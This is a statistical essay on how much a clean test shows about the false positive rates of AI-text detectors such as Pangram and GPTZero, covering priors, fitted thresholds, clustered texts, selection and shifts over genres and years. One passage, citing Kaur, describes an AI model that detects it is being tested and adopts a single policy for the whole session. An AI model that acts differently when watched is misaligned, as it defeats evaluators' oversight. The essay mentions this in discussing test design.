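For a one-sided bound after a clean test, Clopper–Pearson is not wasteful, because it gives the lowest upper bound that keeps 95% coverage. Suppose another method gave a bound of 1% after 200 texts with no false positives. A detector with a true rate of 1.2% would pass such a test 9% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the 5% allowed. The same problem affects any bound below the Clopper–Pearson figure of 1.49%. A tester who wants a lower figure has to accept a lower confidence level or use information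 from outside the test.

### What a Bayesian calculation gives

A Bayesian calculation brings in outside information through the prior. For error rates, statisticians usually choose the prior from the beta family, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It works like a memory of *a* errors and *b* correct results. After a test with *k* errors in *n* texts, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). Its mean is

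(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*),

which is also the probability that the detector wrongly flags the next human-written text.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely. The posterior mean is then (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. For 0 errors in 200, the mean is 1/202, or 0.50%, and the 95% upper bound is 1.48%, almost the same as the exact one-sided bound. Someone who holds the uniform prior can therefore say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.48%. A confidence interval alone does not justify that statement.

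With no errors in 200 texts, the prior behind the Jeffreys interval, Beta(½, ½), gives a posterior mean of 1/402, or 0.25%. The uniform prior gives an estimate about twice as large, although both priors are meant to represent having no information. With 40 errors in 200 texts, the uniform prior would give 20.3% and the Jeffreys prior 20.1%, so the choice between them would make little difference.

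Winkler and colleagues trace the conflict to the absence of errors. In a clean test *k* is zero, so the numerator of the posterior mean is *a*, which comes entirely from the prior. Statisticians also use priors with *a* and *b* close to zero, which can bring the estimate as close to zero as one likes. For the 167 patients who took a new contrast agent without a reaction, the 95% bound ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which "noninformative" prior one picks. These priors are also implausible because they are all symmetric, so before the test they assign a 50% probability to more than half of all patients having a serious reaction.

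The choice of prior affects the probability that the newborn Casey had the disorder, which is 4.9% with a uniform prior for the screening test's false positive rate and 9.4% with the Jeffreys prior.

Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should use a prior that reflects what they know. For the contrast agent, they assume an average risk equal to the old agent's 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both assumptions. After the 167 clean cases, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%.

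This prior is much stronger than its weight of only 28 patients suggests. With *a* = 0.042, it gives even odds that the new agent's risk is below about 1 in 700 million. No doctor would say that about an untested drug. The two judgements were reasonable, but fitting a beta curve to them produced this unreasonable result, so anyone who builds a prior this way should also check what it implies for very low rates.

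### A prior from a detector's record

Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the failure rate of a part that has never failed. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) describe building a prior from records of similar equipment, and report that such priors are often more accurate than noninformative ones. A prior for a detector's false positive rate can be built the same way, from tests of similar detectors.

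According to its model card, Pangram wrongly flagged one or two of roughly 14,000 human texts from the RAID benchmark. Two is the more cautious figure to use. The 200 texts in the audit of AI search engines also came from RAID, so this record is about as similar to the audit as an earlier record can be. A tester can still doubt the record because the developer compiled it, perhaps with another version of the detector, and because the 200 texts may be among the 14,000. One way to account for this doubt is to start from the uniform prior and count each text in the record as only a fraction of a text.

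| Weight given to the record | Texts it counts for | Estimated false positive rate after 0 errors in 200 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50% | 1.48% |
| 1% | 140 | 0.30% | 0.89% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 0.075% | 0.21% |
| Full | 14,000 | 0.021% | 0.044% |

The test result is the same in every row, but the bound varies by a factor of 33. At full weight the new test has almost no effect on the estimate, which would also be 0.021% without it. The weight is a judgement about similarity, and the 200 clean texts can't determine it.

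A record can also make a detector look worse than it is. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 passages in Epoch AI's test, a third of which were fiction. Suppose it then passed 200 news articles without an error. With the record at full weight, the estimate would be 2.9%, almost twice the exact upper bound from the 200 articles alone. But a detector with a 3.8% error rate would pass 200 texts without an error only 4 times in 10,000, so it would be sensible to conclude that the record doesn't apply to news.

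Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors throughout, warning that the choice of an informative prior can be arbitrary and can bias the result. Their simulations are weaker evidence for uniform priors than they appear, because in the main experiment they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. A uniform prior does little harm when a model gets 60% of questions right, but it is a strong and implausible assumption when the error rate is near zero. In that case, it is better to show the results for several priors.

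### Is the rule of three too pessimistic?

Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call the usual methods for zero events "unduly pessimistic" and derive the 2/(5*n*) estimate that Quigley and colleagues recommend. The probability that a repeat of the test would also be clean is 5% if the true rate is 3/*n* and 67% if it is 2/(5*n*).

They are right that pessimism compounds when upper bounds are multiplied. Suppose a university accuses a student only if a detector flags the essay and a second, independent reviewer also judges it AI-written, and neither flagged any of 200 human texts in testing. Each then has an upper bound of 1.49%, and multiplying the two bounds gives a false accusation rate of 0.022%. But if both true rates were 1.49%, both tests would come out clean only once in 400 times. The highest combined rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of two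 clean tests is 0.0056%, about a quarter of the product.

Quigley and colleagues also argue that the rule of three distorts comparisons. In one of their examples, a hospital had 2 serious incidents in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then introduced an extra X-ray check and had no incidents in the next 125 insertions. The rule gives an upper limit of 2.4%, six times the old rate, which makes the new procedure look worse. Their formula gives 0.32%, and they conclude that the risk has fallen.

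The data don't support that conclusion. If the check had changed nothing and the risk were still 0.4%, 125 insertions would pass without an incident 61% of the time. The formula will show an improvement after any clean run of more than 100 insertions, and a run of 101 has a 67% chance of being clean if nothing has changed. For comparing two procedures, the formula is no better than the rule of three, and its mistakes are harder to notice because the result looks like good news.

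A tester who has fixed a tolerance in advance needs a guarantee, such as the 3/*n* bound, rather than a best guess. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for checking automated AI evaluations, uses the bound this way. Its evaluator gave no false signals on 20 components in a control condition. The one-sided bound is 13.9%, below the preset tolerance of 20%, so the evaluator passed. The paper does not claim that the evaluator has no false positives, or that the limit holds for new kinds of components.

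Using the bound in later calculations is misleading, as in Casey's case. Suppose a detector with a clean test on 200 texts flags 1.2% of a newspaper's archive. A researcher who subtracts 1.49% for false positives would conclude that the archive contains no AI writing. Subtracting the Jeffreys estimate of 0.25% leaves almost 1%. Winkler and colleagues therefore advise carrying the whole posterior distribution through the calculation and summarising it only at the end. The result still depends on the prior, so a careful researcher would report the range of results.

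### Which method for which question

| Question | Method | After 0 errors in 200 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Which true rates does the test rule out? | Exact one-sided bound | Rates above 1.49% |
| What range should a table show for several detectors, some of which made errors? | Two-sided Clopper–Pearson or Wilson for all of them | 0–1.83% or 0–1.88% |
| How likely is a false flag on the next human text? | Posterior mean, with the prior stated | 0.50% (uniform), 0.25% (Jeffreys), 0.021% (full RAID record) |
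| How many false flags should a university expect among 10,000 human-written papers? | Whole posterior distribution | With a uniform prior, about 50, and a 5% chance of more than about 150 |
| Is the detector better than an old one with a known rate of 1%? | Probability of a clean test at the old rate | 13%, so the evidence is weak |

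## When a test contains less evidence than its size suggests

The bounds so far assume that every text in a test is an independent trial and that the tester fixed the detector's threshold beforehand. Many real tests break one of these assumptions, and a clean result is then weaker evidence of a low error rate than the number of texts suggests.

### Four detectors on 1,992 human texts

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compares four detectors on 1,992 human-written texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every human text, so the study also measures how often the detectors miss AI writing. Three of the detectors are commercial, and the fourth, RoBERTa-base, is a free program that OpenAI trained on the output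 of GPT-2, an early language model.

The table gives the false positive rate at five fixed thresholds.

| Detector | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| RoBERTa-base | 97.7% | 96.1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% |

Pangram flagged two human texts at the loosest threshold, one at 0.3 and none at 0.5 or above. GPTZero flagged about 14 at every threshold, so it must have scored all of those texts at 0.9 or above.

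Pangram produced no false positives in 1,992 texts, so the upper bound on its true false positive rate is 0.15%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, which they call a policy cap, and then look for a detector that stays within it. Their strict cap is 0.5%. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no false positives in 1,992 independent texts only about once in 22,000 tests, so the data support their conclusion that Pangram meets the cap. Originality.ai also meets it, with an upper bound of about 0.35%, but at a threshold of 0.5 it missed between 3% and 37% of the AI texts, depending on which model wrote them. Pangram missed between 1% and 3%.

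### The bound for a single genre

The 0.15% applies to a mixture in which half the texts come from novels. Someone who wants to check restaurant reviews has only 100 relevant texts. For each genre, the table shows the upper bound that a clean result gives and the false positive rates that the study reports. The reported rates come from thresholds that Jabarian and Imas fitted to the test texts, while Pangram's clean result comes from the fixed threshold of 0.5.

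| Genre | Human texts | Upper bound if clean | Pangram (fitted) | GPTZero (fitted) | Originality.ai (fitted) | RoBERTa-base (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.25% | 53% |
| News | 300 | 0.99% | 0.08% | 1.00% | 0.26% | 78% |
| Blogs | 200 | 1.49% | 0.00% | 0.50% | 0.00% | 65% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 1.49% | 0.50% | 2.38% | 1.70% | 31% |
| Résumés | 192 | 1.55% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.13% | 69% |
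| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 2.95% | 0.75% | 1.00% | 2.18% | 52% |

It takes 598 clean texts to bring the bound below 0.5%, and only the novels have that many. In the other five genres, even a perfect result can't show that a detector meets the cap.

Suppose Pangram's actual false positive rate were 2% on restaurant reviews and zero on everything else. The whole test of 1,992 texts would still come out clean 13% of the time. A review site that relied on the overall bound would expect at most 150 false flags per 100,000 human reviews and get 2,000. Measuring how much the rate differs between kinds of text depends on which texts are tested as well as how many.

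### A cap of 1 in 10,000

Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%. To apply a cap, they adjusted each detector's threshold until its false positive rate on the test texts came as close to the cap as possible. But with 1,992 texts, one false positive is a rate of 0.05%, so the test could not produce a rate between zero and 0.05%. At this setting, the study reports a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, for Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa-base.

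GPTZero had a false positive rate of zero under this cap, but it also missed every AI text. About 14 human texts scored as high as the AI texts, so the only threshold that excluded those human texts flagged nothing.

Pangram made no false positives at a threshold of 0.5. The threshold used for the 0.01% cap is looser, so it flags one human text and misses fewer AI texts. Even the result at 0.5 has an upper bound fifteen times the cap, and checking the cap properly would take almost 30,000 human texts with no false positives. The company, Pangram (2025), nevertheless quotes the result for the cap on its page of third-party evaluations, saying that its detector misses only around 1% of AI texts at a cap of 0.01%. Readers could easily conclude that someone had tested the detector's false positive rate to an accuracy of 1 in 10,000.

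### Thresholds fitted to the test texts

Detectors use different scales, so the same threshold can be strict for one and loose for another. To give each detector its best chance, Jabarian and Imas also fitted a threshold to each genre. They chose the one that maximized Youden's J, which is the true positive rate (the share of AI texts that the detector catches) minus the false positive rate. For Pangram, the fitted thresholds run from 0.0021 on restaurant reviews to 1.0000 on novels, values no one would have picked in advance.

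Choosing the threshold that maximizes Youden's J can raise the false positive rate, because J gives both error rates equal weight. Pangram flagged no human restaurant reviews at a threshold of 0.5 but 0.75% of them at the fitted threshold, which was lower because that catches more AI reviews. Fitting still makes the two error rates, taken together, look better on the texts used for fitting than they will on new ones.

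If a tester sets the threshold just above the highest score of any human text in the test, there will be no false positives, even if the detector assigns scores at random. The zero is therefore no evidence that the detector is good, although it still supports the usual upper limit of 0.15% on the error rate at that threshold.

If each genre has its own threshold, even this bound no longer holds, because each of the six thresholds can turn out too low by chance and the excess errors add up. For new texts in the same mixture of genres, the 95% upper bound rises to 0.53%, the same as after five errors at a fixed threshold, and the average true rate is 0.30%. The test would still have no false positives, but it would no longer show that the detector meets the 0.5% cap.

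Changing what counts as a flag has a similar effect. The company GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong output of its software, an average over sentences that is not meant for classifying whole documents. GPTZero rescored the same texts with a December 2025 version of its software and counted each detector's final label. Its errors fell from about 14 to 1, which lowers the upper bound on its error rate from 1.1% to 0.24%. Pangram's errors rose from 0 to 1, probably because GPTZero counted the label "Possibly AI" as a flag. GPTZero's objection may be right, since users do see the label, but it chose the new rule and tested a newer version after the first results were public.

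Medical researchers have studied this problem for years, because many diagnostic tests also have a cutoff. In *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, Leeflang, Moons and colleagues called cutoffs chosen on the test data "data-driven" and examined how much they exaggerate a test's accuracy. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect for a widely used questionnaire. In the full population, the best cutoff was a score of 8 or higher. In samples of 100 people, the best cutoff varied from 2 to 21, and the estimated share of depressed patients the questionnaire caught was 6.4 percentage points too high on average. With 1,000 people, it was 1.8 points too high. Specificity stayed within 1 point of its true value, which is a small error for a questionnaire but twice the strict policy cap for an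 AI-text detector.

The bias disappeared when the researchers used the cutoff of 8 throughout. Someone testing a detector can likewise fix the threshold before the test, as Jabarian and Imas did with their five thresholds. The maker's default is one option. If there is no sensible default, the tester can set the threshold on half of the texts and count errors on the other half. With 1,992 texts, this leaves 996 for the test, and a clean result then gives an upper bound of 0.30% on the false positive rate.

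A tester who has to use all the texts both to set the threshold and to measure its error rate should aim below the cap. Under the 0.5% cap, Pangram's threshold produced exactly 10 errors in 1,992 texts. A threshold chosen this way has roughly an even chance of a true error rate above 0.5%. To be 95% confident of meeting the cap, the tester should allow no more than four errors in those texts.

### Texts that come in groups

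Excerpts from the same novel are probably not independent. Jabarian and Imas mention that some of the old novels in their corpus have no full stops, so a whole excerpt counts as one sentence. If a detector mistakes one such excerpt for AI writing, it will probably make the same mistake on every excerpt from that novel.

Statisticians measure this dependence with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho), which is the correlation between the errors on two texts from the same group. It is 0 if an error on one excerpt doesn't change the chance of an error on another from the same book, and 1 if the detector flags either all the excerpts from a book or none of them. When errors are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a detector will wrongly flag a second excerpt from a book after wrongly flagging the first.

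For groups of *m* texts each, dependence multiplies the variance of the error count by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

The formula comes from adding the variances of the *m* texts and the *m*(*m* − 1) covariances between them, each equal to ρ times a variance. Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent texts that would provide as much information.

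Jabarian and Imas don't state how many books their 1,000 excerpts come from. Suppose, for illustration, that they come from 100 books, with 10 excerpts from each.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 | 0.43% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 357 | 0.84% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 1.63% |
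| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.95% |

A correlation of just 0.075 would lift the bound for novels above the 0.5% cap. At ρ = 1, the test amounts to a test of 100 books, no matter how many excerpts come from each. The bounds in the first and last rows are exact, but those in between are conservative, because the design effect describes the variance of a count, not the probability of a zero count. At ρ = 0.5, for example, a beta-binomial model, in which the error rate varies from book to book, gives a bound of about 1.0%.

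Complete dependence within the 100 hypothetical books would affect the bound for the whole corpus less, raising it only from 0.15% to 0.27% if the detector's rate is the same in all genres. But if the detector's errors occur only in novels, the overall rate could be as high as 1.5%.

A clean test can't show which row of the table applies. Statisticians estimate ρ by comparing how often two errors occur in the same group with how often this would happen by chance, and a clean test has no errors to compare. A detector that flags all the excerpts from a very small number of books and one that flags single excerpts at random can both produce 1,000 correct results.

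Estimates of ρ therefore have to come from tests with errors. The admissions essays studied by Isley and colleagues can be used for this because each applicant submitted about five. Pangram labelled 2.8% of the 2022 essays as "AI" or "mixed". If those errors were independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one flagged essay, but only 11.9% did. The observed share is also slightly below the share expected under independence in 2020 and 2021, and in all three years for GPTZero's loosest definition of a flag. Estimated from rounded figures, ρ is between about 0.02 and 0.06, which is close to independence. It is probably higher for the books, because ten excerpts from one novel probably have more in common than five essays on different topics.

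Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found stronger dependence among misses in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They had an AI model rewrite each of 642 research abstracts in three ways and ran detectors on all versions. They computed their intervals by resampling whole papers, because versions of the same abstract are related. For the 2023–2025 abstracts, Pangram missed 13.5% of the 1,008 rewrites, with an interval of 11.0% to 16.0%. Treating the rewrites as independent would give about 11.4% to 15.6%. Squaring the ratio of the two widths gives a design effect of 1.4, which implies a ρ of about 0.2 with three rewrites per paper.

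Resampling whole papers, like the ordinary bootstrap, gives an interval of 0% to 0% after a clean result. Karr and colleagues report that interval for both Pangram and GPTZero on the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, where the exact upper bound is 0.97%.

The most extreme dependence in these sources comes from tests of AI models for harmful behaviour. Kaur considers a model that detects that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole session, such as refusing everything. All the answers then result from one decision, so they can provide only a fixed amount of evidence, however many prompts the testers send.

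Dependence is easiest to deal with when planning a test. Drug-safety researchers plan for it in programmes that treat an entire population, and *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of a Pharmacovigilance Study* warns that ignoring the clusters can lead to the wrong sample size and spurious results. A detector test with one excerpt from each of 598 books would establish the 0.5% cap for novels at any value of ρ, which a test with 1,000 excerpts from 100 books can't do. If the test is already over, the tester can report the number of groups as well as the number of texts, with a bound for each. In Epoch AI's test of 495 passages by 99 authors, Pangram and GPTZero made no errors, so the bound is 0.6% counting passages and 3.0% counting authors.

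### The same text counted more than once

An exact copy of a text adds no information, because the detector gives it the same score. Jabarian and Imas started with 2,100 human texts and removed 108 duplicates, including half of the 200 restaurant reviews. If they had kept the duplicates, a clean result on the restaurant reviews would have seemed to give an upper bound of 1.49% on the false positive rate, about half the correct figure.

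Some of their rates nevertheless seem to count each human text four times. At the fitted thresholds, Pangram's false positive rate on news is 0.08%, but a single error in 300 articles would be 0.33%. A rate of 0.08% is one error in 1,200, or four times 300, which fits if the calculation used the human articles once for each of the four AI models and the threshold differed between models. Averaging over four thresholds is fine for describing the results, but it would be a mistake to use the larger number as the denominator of a bound. Counting the 1,992 human texts four times gives 7,968, and zero errors in 7,968 independent texts would give a bound of 0.04%, when the correct one is 0.15%.

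Running several detectors on the same texts doesn't multiply the evidence either. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes a model for estimating how many web pages involve AI. The model assumes that different detectors make independent errors on the same page. This assumption holds on human-written text, but on AI-written text it fails for Pangram 4 and an open model from the same developer. Pangram 4 misses 36% of the AI-written texts that the open model misses, but only 4% of those the open model catches. Adding Pangram 4 to the estimation model as another independent detector would, according to the paper, "count the same evidence twice".

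Testers can avoid double counting by including each distinct text only once for each version of a detector. To do this, they need a list of the texts in each test, because public corpora overlap. For example, a tester who adds a new clean sample from the RAID benchmark to an earlier test on RAID needs to know which texts are in both.

### Picking the winner

Suppose a university tries ten detectors on the same 200 human-written essays, and each has a true false positive rate of 0.5%. Each has a 37% chance of a clean result, so on average three or four of the ten will produce no false positives. The university buys one of those and reports its clean result, although its true false positive rate is the same as that of the other nine.

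Choosing a winner also makes the upper bound less reliable, because the 95% confidence applies only to a detector chosen in advance. If all ten had a true rate of 1.5%, each would have a 4.9% chance of passing 200 texts without an error. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one of them passed would be 39%. The university would then report an upper bound of 1.49% for a detector whose true rate is 1.5%.

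The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% risk by the number of detectors tried. For *t* detectors, the upper bound after a clean result becomes

*p* = 1 − (0.05/*t*)^(1/*n*), or about (3 + ln *t*)/*n*.

The correction is valid even if the detectors tend to make errors on the same texts. With ten detectors and 200 texts, the bound rises from 1.5% to 2.6%. For the four detectors in the study by Jabarian and Imas, it rises from 0.15% to 0.22%, so Pangram's result still meets the 0.5% cap.

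Selection matters most when the detectors are similar and the corpus is small. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts from an editing service and found false positive rates on human-written texts ranging from 0.0% to 100.0%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, so selection can't explain it.

Developers can also select which results to publicise. GPTZero announced that it "tops accuracy" on the texts from Jabarian and Imas. By its own count, GPTZero and Pangram each made one false positive, and GPTZero led only because it missed 52 AI texts while Pangram missed 85. Pangram's page about the same study emphasises Pangram's low false positive rate. A developer could also test one detector on ten corpora and publish only the clean results, and the arithmetic would be the same as for ten detectors on one corpus. Readers can make the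 correction only if they know how many tests there were.

Testing the winner again on new texts, with the same threshold and version, is a better remedy than the correction. The ordinary bound then applies in full, because the tester has named a single detector in advance. To confirm a rate below 0.5%, the second test needs 598 texts with no false positives. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% would pass such a test only 5% of the time, even if it had won the first round.

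## Whether a clean result holds for other texts

A test on new texts confirms a detector's error rate only for the kind of text it contains. The binomial calculation treats the texts as random draws from a population, and the upper bound applies only to that population. If a university tests a detector on 3,000 news articles and finds no errors, the upper bound on the detector's error rate is 0.1% for news articles, but the calculation gives no bound for lab reports.

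### Errors in texts the test left out

Suppose 5% of the papers at a university are lab reports that consist mostly of lists and tables, and the test corpus contains none. If the detector wrongly flags 20% of lab reports and no other papers, its false positive rate at the university is 1%. The test will still find no false positives, whether it includes 3,000 texts or 3 million.

More generally, let *s* be the share of papers of a kind that the test left out, and *b* the upper bound for all the others. The detector might flag every paper of the missing kind, so the overall rate could be as high as

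(1 − *s*) · *b* + *s*.

With *s* = 5% and *b* = 0.1%, this is 5.1%. A larger test lowers *b* but doesn't change *s*. Only information from outside the test, such as results on similar texts, can justify a lower figure.

Emi lists Pangram's false positive rate for 22 kinds of writing. Recipes have the highest, 0.23%, while film scripts and political speeches have 0.0%. Poems have 0.05%, and Wikipedia articles have 0.016% in English but 0.08% in Arabic. Emi explains that recipes and poems are hard because they are short, often lack full sentences and are rarer online than other genres. He advises against running the detector on bullet-point lists, mathematics or text written from a template.

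The list does not give the number of texts behind each rate. Pangram's large test sets have between 10,000 and 10 million texts, and its hand-checked sets have about 1,000. A rate of 0.0% would have an upper bound of 0.3% on 1,000 texts, which is higher than the rate for recipes, and 0.00003% on 10 million. For rates above zero, readers can work out the minimum number of texts. The rate for reviews of American businesses, 0.0004%, requires more than 200,000 texts, because one error in a smaller set would give a higher rate.

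A detector can also do well on a test corpus because of a quirk in the corpus. When Pangram first added Wikipedia to its training data, the new model did very well on Wikipedia articles the developers had held back from the same dataset, but badly on articles they had collected by hand. Emi traces the difference to phonetic spellings of names, which had unusual formatting in the dataset's human-written articles. The model had learned to recognise this formatting, which ordinary Wikipedia articles don't have. Testing on more articles from the same dataset would not have revealed the problem.

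### A threshold that failed on real web pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested how well a benchmark result carries over to real web pages. The test used an open detector from Pangram's developer, with its threshold set to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. The detector then checked pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected before 2022. The web had very little AI-written text then, so nearly every flag counts as a false positive. The detector flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

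The false positives clustered by website. The researchers suspect that the detector was reacting to site templates rather than to the writing. Benchmark texts usually lack menus and repeated page elements, so a test on them would not reveal this problem.

Pangram 4, the commercial detector, did far better. The researchers drew 670 pages at random from each of 30 crawls, 20,100 in all, and gave the detector up to 750 words of each. It flagged two pages, counting "mixed" verdicts as flags, which puts an upper bound of 0.031% on its false positive rate. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of the same pages, none of which Pangram 4 flagged. This also suggests that the open detector's flags were errors rather than early AI writing, although the two detectors share a developer.

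The Pangram 4 result is more useful than a benchmark result for measuring AI writing on the web, because its pages are a random sample from the archive being studied. The sample includes only pages that Common Crawl could reach and that have at least 500 characters of text, so the result doesn't bound the false positive rate for short posts or pages behind a login.

The format in which a text is submitted can also affect the verdict. Isley and colleagues converted admissions essays from files into plain text, then removed headers and essay questions. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, about 2.7% of the total, including 865 that went from "AI" to something else. Nearly half of the essays date from a period when applicants could use AI, so some of the original verdicts may have been right. But a university that uploads whole files can't assume that a clean result on plain text applies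 to those files.

### People writing in a second language

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) reported in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* that detectors of the time wrongly flagged non-native writers' work more often than native writers'. A detector tested only on native speakers could have had a clean result and still wrongly flagged the work of many international students.

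Later tests of newer detectors have not found the same bias. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that false positives were more common among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. Over six years, 1,580 of the 7,462 applicants reported such a test score. If about half of those 1,580 applied before ChatGPT, and GPTZero's strictest setting falsely flagged 0.8% of applicants, it would have flagged only about six of them. With so few errors, a doubling of the rate would be hard to detect. Applicants to a competitive master's program also probably write better English than most people learning the language.

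Desai and colleagues included 657 essays by English learners in their collection of human-written texts. If all of them were among the 9,687 documents on which Pangram 4.1 made no errors, the upper bound on the false positive rate for this group is 0.46%. That bound rules out a severe bias against learners in that version of Pangram, but it is 15 times the 0.031% bound for the whole collection. The result also applies only to these essays, not to text that people draft in their own language and translate with software.

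### Old texts and new ones

Most tests use texts from before ChatGPT, because testers can be almost certain that people wrote them. But the detector's users want to know about texts written now, which may differ from older ones even when they come from the same source.

The admissions essays show a small change before AI use could have caused much of it. The program kept nearly the same essay questions from 2020 to 2022. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, so Isley and colleagues treat all flags from those three years as false.

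| What counts as a flag (share of essays) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 9.0% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 27.5% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts, the share of human essays that Pangram flagged doubled between 2020 and 2022. The applicants may have changed, or a few may already have used AI tools. Either way, a rate measured in 2020 would have been too low for 2022.

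The gap between old and new texts is much wider for research abstracts. Karr and colleagues sampled English abstracts in four disciplines from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. With the same threshold, Pangram flagged 50 (14.9%) of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 30 (8.9%).

| Discipline | Abstracts from 2013–15, none flagged | Upper bound from these | Abstracts from 2023–25 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
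|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 84 | 3.5% | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 70 | 4.2% | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 78 | 3.8% | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 74 | 4.0% | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% |

In chemistry, Pangram flagged only two of the newer abstracts, so its flag rate could be the same for both periods. In theology, if Pangram flagged 26.6% of abstracts in both periods, the probability of no flags among the 74 older ones would be less than one in a billion, so chance can't explain the difference. The usual style of theologians can't explain it either, because theologians also wrote the older abstracts.

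### Why the newer flags are not confirmed errors

Karr and colleagues have no record of how the researchers wrote the newer abstracts, which might contain AI writing. They therefore call the 14.9% and 8.9% figures "flag rates" and use "false positive rate" only for the older abstracts.

Some of their other results suggest that AI editing explains many of the flags. When they had an AI model polish the 2013–2015 abstracts, Pangram flagged 64.4% of them and GPTZero 37.6%. Suppose some recent authors had AI polish their abstracts in the same way, and neither detector made any false positives. Pangram's flag rate of 14.9% would then imply that 23% of the authors did so, and GPTZero's 8.9% would imply 24%. These estimates nearly match, even though the detectors flag polished text at very different rates. If the authors had instead let AI write whole abstracts from their papers, the estimates would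 be 15% and 11%, which agree less closely. This is only a hint, since false positives could produce the same pattern by coincidence.

Pangram's low advertised error rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pangram measured it on abstracts from before ChatGPT. Emi gives a false positive rate of 0.001% for scientific abstracts. At that rate, we would expect far less than one false positive in 336 abstracts, so almost all 50 flags would be correct. But that conclusion holds only if people still write abstracts the way they did before ChatGPT, which is the point in dispute. Researchers who read AI-written text every day may have picked up some of its style, and a detector could mistake their writing for AI.

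Moving the threshold doesn't settle whether the flags are correct. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered Pangram's flag rate only from 15.8% to 14.9%, so most of the flagged abstracts scored above 0.6. AI text would be expected to score that high, but human text sometimes does too. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero scored about 14 human-written texts at 0.9 or higher.

Several kinds of evidence could separate false positives from undisclosed AI use:

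- **Yearly samples.** Isley and colleagues had essays from every year, and the share with an "AI" or "mixed" verdict from Pangram jumped from 2.8% to 27.5% in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Such a sudden rise is hard to explain by a change in human style. Karr and colleagues have no abstracts from 2016 to 2022, so they can't tell a jump from a slow drift.
- **Records of writing.** Drafts and version histories can show how a text came about. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at these, at disclosed AI use and at the author's own explanation before acting on a flag.
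- **Writing under observation.** Researchers can recruit people to write without AI. A collection called AITDNA, used in the study of web pages, has 95 such texts. A detector that flagged none of them would have an upper bound of 3.1%, and a bound of 0.1% would take almost 3,000 texts.

Testers can also compare an author's new texts with older ones by the same author. If a detector flags a theologian's abstracts from 2015 as well as those from 2025, the writer's style is the likely cause. If it flags only the new ones, AI use is more likely, although that style may have changed.

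Without such evidence, a dispute over one text can remain unresolved. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the prize had not reached a conclusion when the researchers who studied web pages described the case.

### When a detector supplies the labels

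Desai and colleagues also collected 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every AI model they tested. Pangram 4.1 labelled 188 as AI and 812 as human, and the researchers used these labels to measure how well other models did.

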